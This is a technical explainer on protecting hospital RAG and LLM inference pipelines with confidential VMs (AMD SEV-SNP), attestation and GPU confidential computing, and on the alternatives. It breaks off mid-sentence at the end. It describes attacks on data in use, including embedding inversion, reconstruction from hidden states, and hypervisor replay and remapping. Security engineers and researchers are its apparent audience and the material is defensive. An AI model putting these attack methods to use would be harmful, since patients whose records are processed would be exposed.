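# Confidential virtual machines and their alternatives for protecting AI retrieval and inference

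## What a retrieval and inference pipeline exposes, and to whom

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model and a collection of documents. A search program finds the passages most relevant to a question and sends them to the model with the question, so the answer can draw on material that wasn't in the model's training data. Researchers at Facebook introduced the method in 2020. It is useful to hospitals, banks and law firms because most of what they want to ask about is in their own files.

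Because the models are large and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of their arithmetic are expensive, organizations usually host the documents, search index and model with a cloud provider. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that such a provider may see the queries, the retrieved passages and the model's intermediate representations. They name healthcare among the fields where this is a problem.

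Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use, meaning in a computer's memory while a program works on it. Encryption on disks and networks is routine. Protecting data in use is the newer problem, and *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the field's industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, treats it as the remaining gap in protection. A RAG system has a lot of data in use.

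### One question in a hospital's system

Suppose a hospital has put ten years of discharge letters, clinic notes and laboratory reports into a RAG system on rented machines. A doctor types, "Why did we take Anna Weber off warfarin in 2023?" The patient is invented, but the steps for answering the question are ordinary. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes most of them.

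Much of the exposure happens before the doctor asks anything. During ingestion, the hospital uploads its letters over an encrypted connection and the cloud stores them on an encrypted disk. But a program that extracts text from a scan or a PDF has to decrypt the file first, which puts the whole letter, including name, date of birth and diagnosis, in ordinary memory. Chunking then cuts the letter into passages, or chunks. Their size is a compromise, because a long chunk mixes several topics and a short one loses the sense of the text. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning and can be used to find similar texts. One common OpenAI model produces 1,536 numbers per chunk. The embedding model works on readable text, so the chunk and its embedding are both in memory for a while.

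The embeddings go into a vector database, which returns the stored embeddings closest to the query's embedding. The original text chunks must also be stored, either in the same records or in a store that the index points to, because the language model needs the text. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG for *SoK* and found no mention of protecting these chunks.

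Now the doctor presses enter. The question crosses the network under encryption, and the hospital's application in the cloud decrypts it on arrival. The embedding model turns it into a vector *q*, and the database compares *q* with each candidate vector *d*, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

An ordinary processor needs the actual values of *q* and *d* to compute this. The list of matches also lets an observer link one doctor's question to particular records, even if the observer cannot read the records.

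A reranker, usually a second and slower model, then scores each candidate passage against the question and reorders the list. At this stage, the plaintext in memory includes information about patients other than Anna Weber. A search for "warfarin" will bring up letters about other patients who took it, and the reranker has to process those letters before the system can drop them. The system then fetches the original text of the top-ranked passages and combines it with the instructions and the question into a single prompt. This prompt is probably the most useful thing in the pipeline for an attacker to steal, because the system has already picked out the relevant parts of the record.

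Generation moves the prompt into the GPU's memory, next to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Each layer of the model transforms the prompt into internal states, long lists of numbers that aren't readable as text but can still reveal the prompt. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, took the internal states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model and reconstructed the input, a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 on F1 token matching, which penalises both wrong and missing tokens. The attack used the model's weights, which an operator hosting an openly published model would already have.

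The model generates the answer token by token in plaintext, and the answer is encrypted for its return to the doctor. The application determines what data remains afterwards. Bodea and colleagues point to logs, conversation histories and caches, from which a later query or an unauthorised user can extract an old prompt or answer. Everyone with access to the running system can still read a log on an encrypted disk, and the log remains for months or years after the request.

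### Why the usual encryption stops short

Disk encryption protects data if someone steals the drive, and network encryption protects it from eavesdroppers in transit, but neither protects it while it is being processed. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that a language model needs direct access to its inputs and weights because inference consists mostly of matrix multiplication on those values. The parser, embedding model and reranker also need direct access to the data they process.

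On a conventional cloud server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read that memory. That includes an administrator with enough privilege and an intruder who steals the administrator's credentials. The hypervisor is the host software that starts and schedules virtual machines and supplies their resources. It runs beneath the hospital's operating system, so access rules set there cannot restrict it. The decryption keys for the disk and the network are usually in the same memory. The European Data Protection Supervisor's page *confidential computing* describes the remaining risk similarly and adds that unauthorised people may modify the data as well as read them.

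### Embeddings are not anonymous

It is tempting to think that the vector database, at least, is safe to hand over. A row of 1,536 decimals has no name in it and no obvious way back to one. But an embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, and an attacker can exploit exactly this. Given a stolen embedding *e* and access to the embedding model φ, the attacker looks for the text whose own embedding lies nearest:

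x̂ = arg max over *x* of cos(φ(*x*), *e*)

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a method for recovering text from its embedding, since trying every possible sentence is impossible. One trained model makes a first guess from the embedding, and another repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names, it recovered 89% of the full names.

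The most recent figure for a commercial model comes from Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*. They attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with the same method and recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions of the same length. The health prompts were not patient records, and stock phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five workstation GPUs.

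A hospital's chunks are longer than that, which helps only partly. In experiments by Morris and colleagues on an older OpenAI model, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for texts of about 81, but the attack still recovered most of the individual words. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and found the same sensitivity to length. Even a garbled sentence recovered from a medical record is a breach if it contains the right name and the right drug.

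According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a survey of the methods, every attack that reconstructs text from embeddings requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts paired with their embeddings. An operator who hosts the hospital's entire pipeline has the model, but could also read the chunks directly. Inversion matters more when someone has the vectors without the text, for example a separate company that hosts only the vector database, or a thief who steals a backup of it. In those cases the hospital should protect the embeddings as carefully as the letters.

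### Who wants what hidden from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three parties to an inference: the data owner, the model owner and the service provider. On shared machines there are also the provider's other customers, or tenants.

| Party | What it brings | What it wants hidden, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner (the hospital) | Records, questions | Records, questions and answers, from the cloud operator, the model owner and other tenants |
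| Model owner | Weights and architecture | Weights and architecture, from the cloud operator and the hospital |
| Cloud operator | Servers, GPUs, network, hypervisor | Its customers' data and models, from its own staff and systems, so that it can assure customers it has no access |
| Other tenants | Their own workloads on the same hardware | Their own data, from the hospital and everyone else |

A cloud operator benefits from being unable to read the data, because it then has less to answer for when an employee misuses their access or an intruder gets in. Under the US HIPAA Security Rule, as printed in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), a hospital may let another company hold or process electronic patient records on its behalf only under a contract or similar arrangement that obliges the company to safeguard them. A contract gives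 the hospital a remedy, but it does not technically prevent the operator from reading the records through the hypervisor.

The harder conflict is between the hospital and the model owner. If the model owner supplies the software as well as the weights, the hospital sends patient records into a program that it may not be allowed to inspect and that could copy every prompt to an outside server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest letting the data owner verify which software is running and audit where the data go inside it. Without that, the hospital has to trust the model owner too, however well the hardware keeps the operator out. A hospital that runs an openly published model on software it chooses mostly avoids this conflict, because there are no secret weights to protect.

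NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, its guidance for such deployments, divides the roles more finely, separating the application developer from the data owner. It lists the application's logging of prompts and answers among the things that hardware protection does not prevent.

### Two attackers and three properties

Whether a defence works depends on what the operator is willing to do. An honest-but-curious server runs the agreed computation correctly, but its operator tries to learn from everything that passes through it. Dong and colleagues assume the adversary is a company that hosts some layers of a model, follows the protocol, and secretly stores the internal states to invert later. In the hospital's case, the adversary could be an administrator who browses memory dumps and changes nothing.

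A malicious host may also alter software, memory, messages or hardware settings. It could replace the retrieval program with a version that sends each prompt elsewhere, feed the system an old copy of a database, or return a false answer. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor is also a malicious host, whatever the cloud company's intentions, so a hospital that plans only for a curious host is making a rather strong assumption about its provider's security.

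The HIPAA rule defines three properties that an attack can damage. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people or processes do not get the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority. Availability means that an authorised person can access and use it on demand. A stranger who reads the doctor's question has breached confidentiality. Changing "stopped after a bleed" to "stopped at patient's request" violates integrity, and the next prescription may hurt Anna Weber. Confidentiality and integrity are hard to separate when the host is malicious, because the easiest way to read protected data is often to tamper with the program that handles it.

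The rule obliges hospitals to ensure all three properties, but hiding data can't ensure availability, because the owner of a machine can always switch it off. NVIDIA therefore trusts the platform operator to provide availability, and the Confidential Computing Consortium puts denial-of-service attacks outside the scope of its technology. The hospital has to cover that risk with backups, a second provider and a plan for working without the system.

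### Trusted hardware and the alternatives

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's operator and other software. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data inside it, or change the code. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE, with its memory encrypted so that the host cannot read it. AMD SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's EPYC server processors, is one technology for building CVMs.

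Isolation is of little use to the hospital if it cannot tell an isolated machine from an ordinary one presented as isolated. Attestation addresses this with a signed report in which the hardware proves to a remote party what software it started and in what configuration. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. One of its examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send records to a machine not known to be in a good state. The hospital can keep its records encrypted and hand over the key only after the check succeeds, a step known as key release.

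Every such check ultimately depends on a trust anchor, a component that is assumed to be trustworthy and from which every other assurance derives. A web browser's trust anchor is its built-in list of root certificates. For a trusted execution environment (TEE), it is typically the processor and the manufacturer's signing keys, so a hospital that uses a TEE to avoid trusting its cloud operator has to trust the chip maker instead.

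One answer to the hospital's problem is based on that exchange. It isolates the computation in hardware, so the pipeline can work on plaintext where the operator cannot reach it. A second answer is software-only obfuscation, which applies secret transformations to text, embeddings or weights that still let ordinary hardware compute on them. Its protection depends on whether the operator can undo the transformations. A third is to compute on encrypted data. With homomorphic encryption, for instance, the server performs arithmetic on values it cannot read, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. Designers can also combine these methods, for example by encrypting the search and running the language model inside a TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore regards hardware and cryptography as complementary, but warns that combinations generally reduce speed and scale.

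## How an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine keeps its host out

On an ordinary rented server, the hospital has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the management and monitoring software, and anyone who gains control of one of them. With a confidential virtual machine (CVM) built on AMD SEV-SNP, the hospital no longer has to trust any of these, but it still has to trust AMD, the software inside the virtual machine, and whoever has physical custody of the server.

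The strongest argument for hardware isolation is that a hospital doesn't have to trust its cloud company with patient records. The hospital can't vet the company's staff or audit its hypervisor, but it can choose what runs in its own virtual machine. AMD makes the processor but doesn't run the server, so it could reach the records only through a flaw in the chip or misuse of its signing keys. Applications need no changes, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer SEV-SNP cloud machines.

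Relying on one company is risky because a flaw in AMD's design exposes every customer at once. The technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) acknowledges this risk and notes that researchers have already extracted the secret behind the attestation keys from first-generation SEV-SNP chips.

The company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building that houses the server. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP protects against that company as hypervisor operator but requires trusting it with physical custody of the machine. That trust is reasonable if the hospital fears a remote intruder or an administrator with a stolen password, since neither can open the server's case. If the hospital fears the cloud company itself, the protection depends partly on the company choosing not to tamper with the hardware.

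AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the hypervisor, the host's BIOS, device drivers, attached devices and other virtual machines are all malicious and may conspire, according to the white paper that introduced it (AMD, 2020). For its earlier technologies, SEV and SEV-ES, AMD had assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious.

### Keys, memory and registers

Every processor with SEV-SNP contains a small second processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores and runs firmware that AMD signs. When the hypervisor launches a CVM, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for it and loads the key into a slot in the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from the memory modules. The hypervisor can request these steps, but it can't read the key. The number of keys a processor supports limits how many CVMs can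 be active on a server at once. AMD's table of features by processor generation lists 15 keys for the first EPYC series and 1,006 for the 9004 series.

The memory controller encrypts data when writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. Anna Weber's discharge letter is therefore plaintext in the processor's registers and caches, where programs work on it, and ciphertext in memory, where a hypervisor would try to read it. The controller uses AES and mixes in the physical address. The same text therefore encrypts differently at two addresses, so an attacker gains nothing by copying an encrypted block to another address.

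The virtual machine, or guest, can't keep all of its memory private because it has to exchange data with disks and network cards, which can't use its key. The guest's operating system marks each page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, as private or shared, and copies outgoing data into a shared page. The host can read everything in a shared page, so the hospital still needs disk and network encryption. AMD's newer Trusted I/O feature lets a device that has proved its identity access private memory directly. A GPU needs its own protection and attestation.

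The guest's registers also need protection, because the processor saves them to memory each time the guest stops running. This happens often, for example when a device raises an interrupt. The first version of SEV saved the registers in plaintext, even though they can hold part of a password or a prompt. SEV-ES encrypts the saved registers with the guest's key, and SEV-SNP also blocks the hypervisor from writing to them.

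The hypervisor can no longer read the guest's registers to see what the guest wants. Instead, the guest's operating system puts each request in a shared page, with only the values the hypervisor needs, and should check the reply before using it. In AMD's example of a false reply, the hypervisor understates how much space the processor needs to save its extended registers. The guest then sets aside too little memory, and the processor writes past the end of it. To prevent this, the Secure Processor can check such answers at launch and correct unsafe ones.

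### Old data in the right place

Encryption stops the host from reading memory, but the host can still do damage because of nested paging, the two-step address translation that virtual machines use. The guest's operating system translates a program's address into a guest physical address, which it treats as real memory. The hypervisor's tables then translate that into a system physical address, where the data are stored. The hypervisor must control the second step to divide memory among customers.

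Suppose the hospital's application keeps a list of authorised users in one page of memory, and deletes a doctor's name when she leaves. In a replay attack, a malicious host that copied the encrypted page before the deletion could put the old copy back. The key and the address are the same, so the page decrypts correctly and the doctor has access again. In a remapping attack, the hypervisor points a guest address at a different page of memory. The hypervisor could also map two guest addresses to the same page, so that writing to one changes the other, or overwrite a page with junk.

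AMD concedes that none of this compromises a guest directly. The harm depends on what the guest's software does with the wrong data, which is hard to predict. SEV-SNP therefore aims to ensure that when a guest reads a private page, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

### The Reverse Map Table, worked on one page

The processor enforces the rule with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has a 16-byte entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory. A server with a terabyte of memory needs a table of about 4 gigabytes. Each entry records the page's owner, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it, a step called validation. Software can't write to the table directly. The hypervisor assigns pages with a special instruction, and only the guest can validate its pages.

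The processor consults the table whenever a guest reads or writes a private page, and whenever the hypervisor writes to any page. Here is what happens to the list of users if it is at guest address A, in physical page X, and the host wants the guest to see something else:

| Step | Entry for page X | Entry for page Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hypervisor assigns X to the guest at address A | Guest, A, not validated | Hypervisor | The guest can't use the page yet |
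| 2. The guest validates A | Guest, A, validated | Hypervisor | The application stores the list there |
| 3. The hypervisor tries to write the old ciphertext over X | Guest, A, validated | Hypervisor | The processor blocks the write |
| 4. The hypervisor assigns Y to the guest, also at A | Guest, A, validated | Guest, A, not validated | The guest still reads X |
| 5. The hypervisor redirects A to Y, and the guest reads A | Guest, A, validated | Guest, A, not validated | The processor raises an exception in the guest |

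The host might also take X back, restore the old ciphertext and assign X to the guest again. That fails too, because every new assignment clears the validation mark, so the guest's next read causes an exception. Mapping two guest addresses to X fails because X's entry can hold only one.

This protection also depends on the guest's operating system. In step 5, it has already validated A, so an exception there means that the host has tampered with the mapping. The safe response is to shut down. If the operating system validated A again, it would accept whatever page the host had put there. AMD suggests that a guest validate all its memory at boot and refuse to validate any more, except memory added to the machine later.

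The guarantee also depends on the table being set up correctly at boot. Researchers prevented this in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

The table controls access to memory but doesn't check the contents. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD* says SEV-SNP keeps authentication tags on each page, which would detect any change to the stored data. In AMD's own documents, however, those tags protect pages that the hypervisor has moved to disk. SEV-SNP protects pages in memory by stopping unauthorized software from writing to them, so it doesn't protect against someone who alters the signals between the processor and memory.

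### Privilege levels inside the guest

So far this section has treated everything in the guest as equally trusted, but a hospital might not want to do that. If an attacker uses a malicious PDF to exploit a bug in the text extractor and then takes over the guest's operating system, they can access everything in the guest.

SEV-SNP can divide a guest into four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. The RMP entry for each page also records what each level may do with that page. A small security program at level 0 can keep its keys in pages that the main operating system can't read. Such a program can provide a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records what a computer loaded at startup.

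Level 0 can also run a paravisor, a layer that handles the SEV-SNP procedures for an operating system that wasn't written for them. Microsoft uses its own in Azure. This paravisor makes moving old systems much easier, but it also puts the cloud operator's code inside the protected guest. The hospital then has to trust that code as it trusts the rest of its software.

### Ciphertext hiding

The processor doesn't check the RMP when the hypervisor reads a guest's page, because AMD expected encryption to protect the contents. But the encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor that keeps rereading one location can tell when the value changes and when an earlier value returns. If a program stores a yes-or-no result there, the hypervisor sees two ciphertexts alternate and only has to work out which is which. Researchers have built practical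 attacks that exploit this.

AMD's remedy is ciphertext hiding, introduced with its Zen 5 processors. When it is on, a hypervisor that reads a guest's private memory gets the same fixed value for every byte. The setting is optional, as Christopherson (2025), in *[GIT PULL] KVM*, noted when proposing support for it in the Linux hypervisor, and the host has to turn it on. The hospital can require it in the guest's launch policy, and the firmware then will not launch the guest on a machine where it is off. Ciphertext hiding applies only to reads by the processor, so a device wired to the memory modules can still record the ciphertext.

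### From launch to signed report

The hospital can find out through attestation whether its cloud operator has turned all of this on. The process starts at launch. The hypervisor supplies the guest's first contents page by page, and the Secure Processor computes a running hash over them. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the procedure. Leaving out some minor fields, and starting from *D*₀ = 0, the hash after page *i* is

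*D*ᵢ = SHA-384(*D*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ SHA-384(contentsᵢ) ‖ typeᵢ ‖ permissionsᵢ ‖ addressᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. Each hash includes the one before it, so changing a single byte, moving a page or loading two pages in a different order changes the final result. That result is the measurement. The firmware leaves out the contents of a few special pages, such as the one in which it gives the guest secret keys for communicating with the Secure Processor.

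The measurement covers different things depending on how the hospital starts the machine. In a typical direct boot, it covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial files the kernel needs, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. Ubuntu's documentation shows that the kernel, its initial files and its command line are measured only if a launch option is on. If it is off, the hospital can't tell from the measurement that the host has swapped the kernel.

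The measurement also leaves out anything the guest loads later, which includes most of a retrieval system. The usual way to extend it is to put a hash of the main disk image in the measured startup files and have the kernel check each block it reads against that hash.

Once the guest is running, it can request a report from the Secure Processor over a channel that the hypervisor cannot read, or alter without detection. The request includes 64 bytes that the guest chooses, called the report data. Without this data, a malicious host could easily run a genuine CVM, collect its report, and present it to the hospital from an ordinary server. The hospital would find nothing wrong with the report and would send its records to that server.

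To rule this out, the guest creates a new key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report data. The hospital then encrypts its connection to that public key, and only the guest has the private key that can decrypt it. The guest can also include a random number the hospital has just sent, to show that the report is new.

The Secure Processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a chip-specific secret and the version numbers of the installed firmware and microcode. Firmware can compute the keys for older versions but not for newer ones, so a host that hasn't installed a security fix can't get a report signed with the fixed version's key. The hypervisor may set the reported version lower than the installed version, for instance while customers are still fetching new certificates, but never higher.

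AMD certifies each VCEK through a chain of signatures. Its root key signs an intermediate key for the processor family, and that key signs the certificate for the individual chip's VCEK. A VCEK identifies the physical chip, which some cloud companies would rather not do, so AMD offers them a substitute key derived from a secret it keeps for each company.

### What the hospital must compare

A valid signature proves only that a genuine AMD processor produced the report. The hospital's verifier has to compare the contents with what the hospital expects:

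| Item | What the verifier should find | The risk if it doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | A chain to a copy of AMD's root key that the verifier already holds, with nothing revoked | An attacker substitutes another root key and forges the report |
| Measurement | The hash that the hospital computed in advance | The host has loaded different software |
| Report data | The hash of this connection's public key, and the random number if the hospital sent one | The report is old or comes from another machine |
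| Policy | Debugging off, and ciphertext hiding required where the chip has it | The host can use debugging commands to decrypt memory |
| Firmware versions | Nothing below the hospital's minimum | The host is running firmware with a known flaw |
| Platform information | Ciphertext hiding on, and a completed boot check that no two addresses lead to the same memory | The machine lacks a protection the hospital counts on |

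A valid signature doesn't show that the guest requested the report, because AMD's specification also allows the host to request a report on a guest. The host's report is genuine and contains the right measurement, but the firmware fills its report data with zeros and marks it as the host's in the privilege level field. A verifier that ignored both fields would accept a report from the host, which SEV-SNP is meant to keep out.

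The hospital can also have the Secure Processor do part of the check at launch. The hospital signs an identity block, which states the expected measurement and policy, and the Secure Processor doesn't complete the launch if the guest doesn't match. Without an identity block, a modified guest runs until somebody inspects its report. That is usually harmless if the hospital releases no keys or records until the report has passed.

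### An identity, not a character reference

Attestation succeeds even if the model owner's program leaks the hospital's prompts. The program's measurement is the same every time, the Secure Processor signs the report, and the verifier finds the hash it expected. This confirms that the program the hospital approved is running, but does not check whether that program leaks data.

How far a measurement can be trusted therefore depends on how well someone has inspected the program. That person has to read the source code, build the program from it, and get the same hash as the machine in the cloud. Matching the hash can be difficult, since a build that stores the date in the finished file produces a different hash each time. Asad and colleagues say each component needs a build that anyone can reproduce byte for byte. If a supplier keeps its source code secret, the hospital can confirm that it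 has the supplier's program but can't check what the program does.

The measurement also describes the guest only at launch. If an attacker later breaks in through a bug, the measurement stays the same, and a new report would look as good as the first. An attacker who breaks in before the guest requests its report could even make the guest include a key that the attacker holds.

### What AMD leaves out

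SEV-SNP's threat model excludes availability, as confidential computing generally does. However, AMD does guarantee that a guest can't take over the machine and lock out the hypervisor.

Many side channels are also outside the threat model. A side channel leaks information through some effect of a computation, such as its timing or memory use. The hypervisor manages the page tables, so it can see which pages a guest uses and when, though not what they contain. The 2020 white paper also excludes attacks that identify which program a guest is running, on the grounds that the data are usually more sensitive than the software. AMD's more recent bulletin, *SNPeek*, responds to research on side channels in CVMs and classifies all the techniques in that research as known and out of scope. However, according to AMD, ciphertext hiding and a feature that protects the processor's performance counters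 deal with two of the leaks on Zen 5 chips.

For the rest, AMD advises programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. This is established practice in cryptographic software, but a vector database can't easily follow it. Its index is fast because it searches only the part of the collection likely to contain a match, and that part depends on the question. A host that sees which memory pages are accessed might learn something about what the doctor asked, although inferring a diagnosis from page numbers would take a lot more work.

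The hospital is still responsible for bugs in the guest, and a CVM gives attackers a new way to reach them. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) explains that Linux developers have traditionally assumed that hardware is trustworthy. In a CVM, the host controls most of what the kernel treats as hardware. The host can send malformed data to a driver to try to trigger a bug, or send well-formed but harmful data, such as the wrong time or predictable input for the random number generator.

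Memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. But in its white paper, AMD also put live physical attacks on the connection between processor and memory out of scope, and described them as very complex and requiring significant access and resources. Researchers have since carried out such attacks with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the memory and the motherboard. AMD's feature table now lists physical attack mitigations for its EPYC 9006 series.

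### Intel, Arm and Amazon

Other companies sell hardware isolation too, and the main difference for the hospital is whom it has to trust instead of the hypervisor operator:

| Technology | What it isolates | Whom the customer must trust, besides the isolated software |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD and the physical host |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel and the physical host |
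| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The chip's manufacturer, the suppliers of its security firmware, and the physical host |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A section split off from a customer's own virtual machine | Amazon, including its hypervisor |

Intel TDX is the closest alternative to SEV-SNP, so choosing between them is largely a choice of chip maker. An Intel-signed program called the TDX Module runs in a special mode of the main processor and manages the protected machines. Intel's white paper lists the processor, this module and Intel's other signed components as trusted, and the host's operating system, BIOS, devices and administrator as untrusted. Like AMD, Intel does not claim to prevent denial of service by the host, and TDX offers no defence against someone who replays old memory contents by physical means.

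Arm publishes the design for CCA, but other companies make the chips, including some cloud operators that design processors for their own data centres. If the hospital rented a realm on one of those processors, it would depend on its cloud operator for the hardware as well as the data centre.

Nitro Enclaves protect against a different attacker. An enclave can keep patient records from the hospital's administrators, or from malware in the hospital's main virtual machine. But Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation and Amazon signs the attestation, so the hospital has to trust Amazon's claim that Amazon can't see the records.

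## How the protection extends to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects data in the main processor's memory, but the hospital's language model runs on a GPU. The GPU has its own memory, which AMD's encryption doesn't cover, and it has to compute on plaintext. To reach the GPU, the prompt about Anna Weber must leave the CVM and cross PCIe, the host-controlled link between the processor and its add-on devices. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can also read GPU memory directly, through address ranges that the GPU opens to the rest of the machine. If the hospital rented a CVM with an ordinary GPU, the host could therefore read the prompt.

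Academic researchers worked on this problem before NVIDIA sold a solution. Graviton, a design from 2018, required changes inside the GPU that only the manufacturer could make, so its designers had to test it by emulation. NVIDIA made its own changes in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept them in the next generation, Blackwell. These changes enable GPU confidential computing, a mode that blocks the host from accessing GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the CVM. The mode works only with a CVM.

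NVIDIA's published overviews of the design omit many details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the rest from driver code, patents and experiments.

### Closing the GPU to the host

When the GPU starts, a small security processor inside it boots first and checks the firmware for the other parts. The NVIDIA driver, which runs inside the CVM, supplies some of that firmware. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, a guide to building such systems, the host has no NVIDIA driver. The driver in the CVM has to put the firmware in memory that the host can alter, but the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures before running it, so altered firmware won't start.

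The driver and the GPU then agree on keys using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating hardware. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends a public value and combines the one it receives with its own secret. Both get the same master secret, which someone who recorded the exchange can't compute. They derive their working keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys for the H100, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and, in most cases, for each direction of traffic. The hypervisor can't read them, because one copy is in the CVM's private memory and the other is inside the GPU.

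Most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region. The parts of the GPU that do the arithmetic can use only this region, and any attempt to reach outside it causes a fault. The copy engines can move data into and out of the region, but their hardware encrypts whatever they take out.

The GPU doesn't encrypt the protected region of its memory. Its memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't insert an interposer between the two, as they could with ordinary memory modules. An attacker could still open the package and probe the connections, but NVIDIA's threat model excludes that.

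A firewall on the PCIe link blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confidential computing mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the server's remote management controller to anonymous information about the card's health.

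The hospital can't turn on these protections from inside its CVM. According to the *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023), only a privileged command on the host can switch an H100 between "on", "off" and "devtools" modes. Devtools mode keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters so that programmers can tune their software. An operator could leave a GPU in the wrong mode, by mistake or on purpose, so the hospital has to check the mode through attestation.

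### One batch of prompts, there and back

Inference software usually processes several prompts together, because a GPU handles a batch more efficiently than one prompt at a time. Suppose the software batches the question about warfarin with seven others from the same hospital. The model's weights are already in the GPU's protected region because they arrived by the same route at startup.

The application converts the eight prompts into numeric tokens in the CVM's private memory. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, encrypts the tokens with a key for traffic to the GPU. It then writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in the CVM's shared memory, which both the GPU and the host can read.

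A copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region. The model computes on the plaintext there at the GPU's normal speed, producing one new token for each of the eight prompts at each step. A copy engine encrypts the new tokens with a separate key for traffic from the GPU and places them in a staging buffer. The software in the CVM checks and decrypts them, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. The application then converts the tokens back into text and sends each answer to the doctor who requested it over an encrypted connection.

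The host sees ciphertext pass through the buffer. It can also see when data moves and roughly how much, so it could probably estimate the length of an answer.

The encryption method is AES-GCM, which produces an authentication tag along with the ciphertext. For message *n* with plaintext *P*ₙ and key *K*,

(*C*ₙ, *T*ₙ) = AES-GCM(*K*, IVₙ, *P*ₙ)

where *C*ₙ is the ciphertext, *T*ₙ is the tag, and IVₙ is a 96-bit number that must be different for every message under the same key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. The changing number also makes identical prompts encrypt differently, so the host can't recognise a repeated question from its ciphertext.

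The same number protects against replay. The sender and receiver each keep a count and increase it after every message. The receiver never relies on a number sent with the data. Suppose the host saves message 7 and sends it again when the GPU expects message 12. The GPU checks the old ciphertext with the number for message 12, the tags don't match, and decryption fails. Dropping a message or swapping two causes the same error. NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the numbers run out.

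In this respect, data crossing PCIe is better protected than data in the CVM's own memory, where SEV-SNP blocks unauthorised writes but adds no tags. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA aims to protect both PCIe and ordinary memory against interposers. NVIDIA can do this for PCIe, but protecting ordinary memory depends on the processor's maker, and AMD's white paper excludes such attacks.

### Checking the GPU

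The hospital still needs to know that the device at the other end is a real NVIDIA GPU in the right mode. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each chip. The GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses this second key to sign its reports.

A program called the verifier usually runs inside the CVM. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, describes how the CVM sends the GPU a random number and the GPU includes it in the signed report, so the host can't substitute an old one. The verifier then has to check the following:

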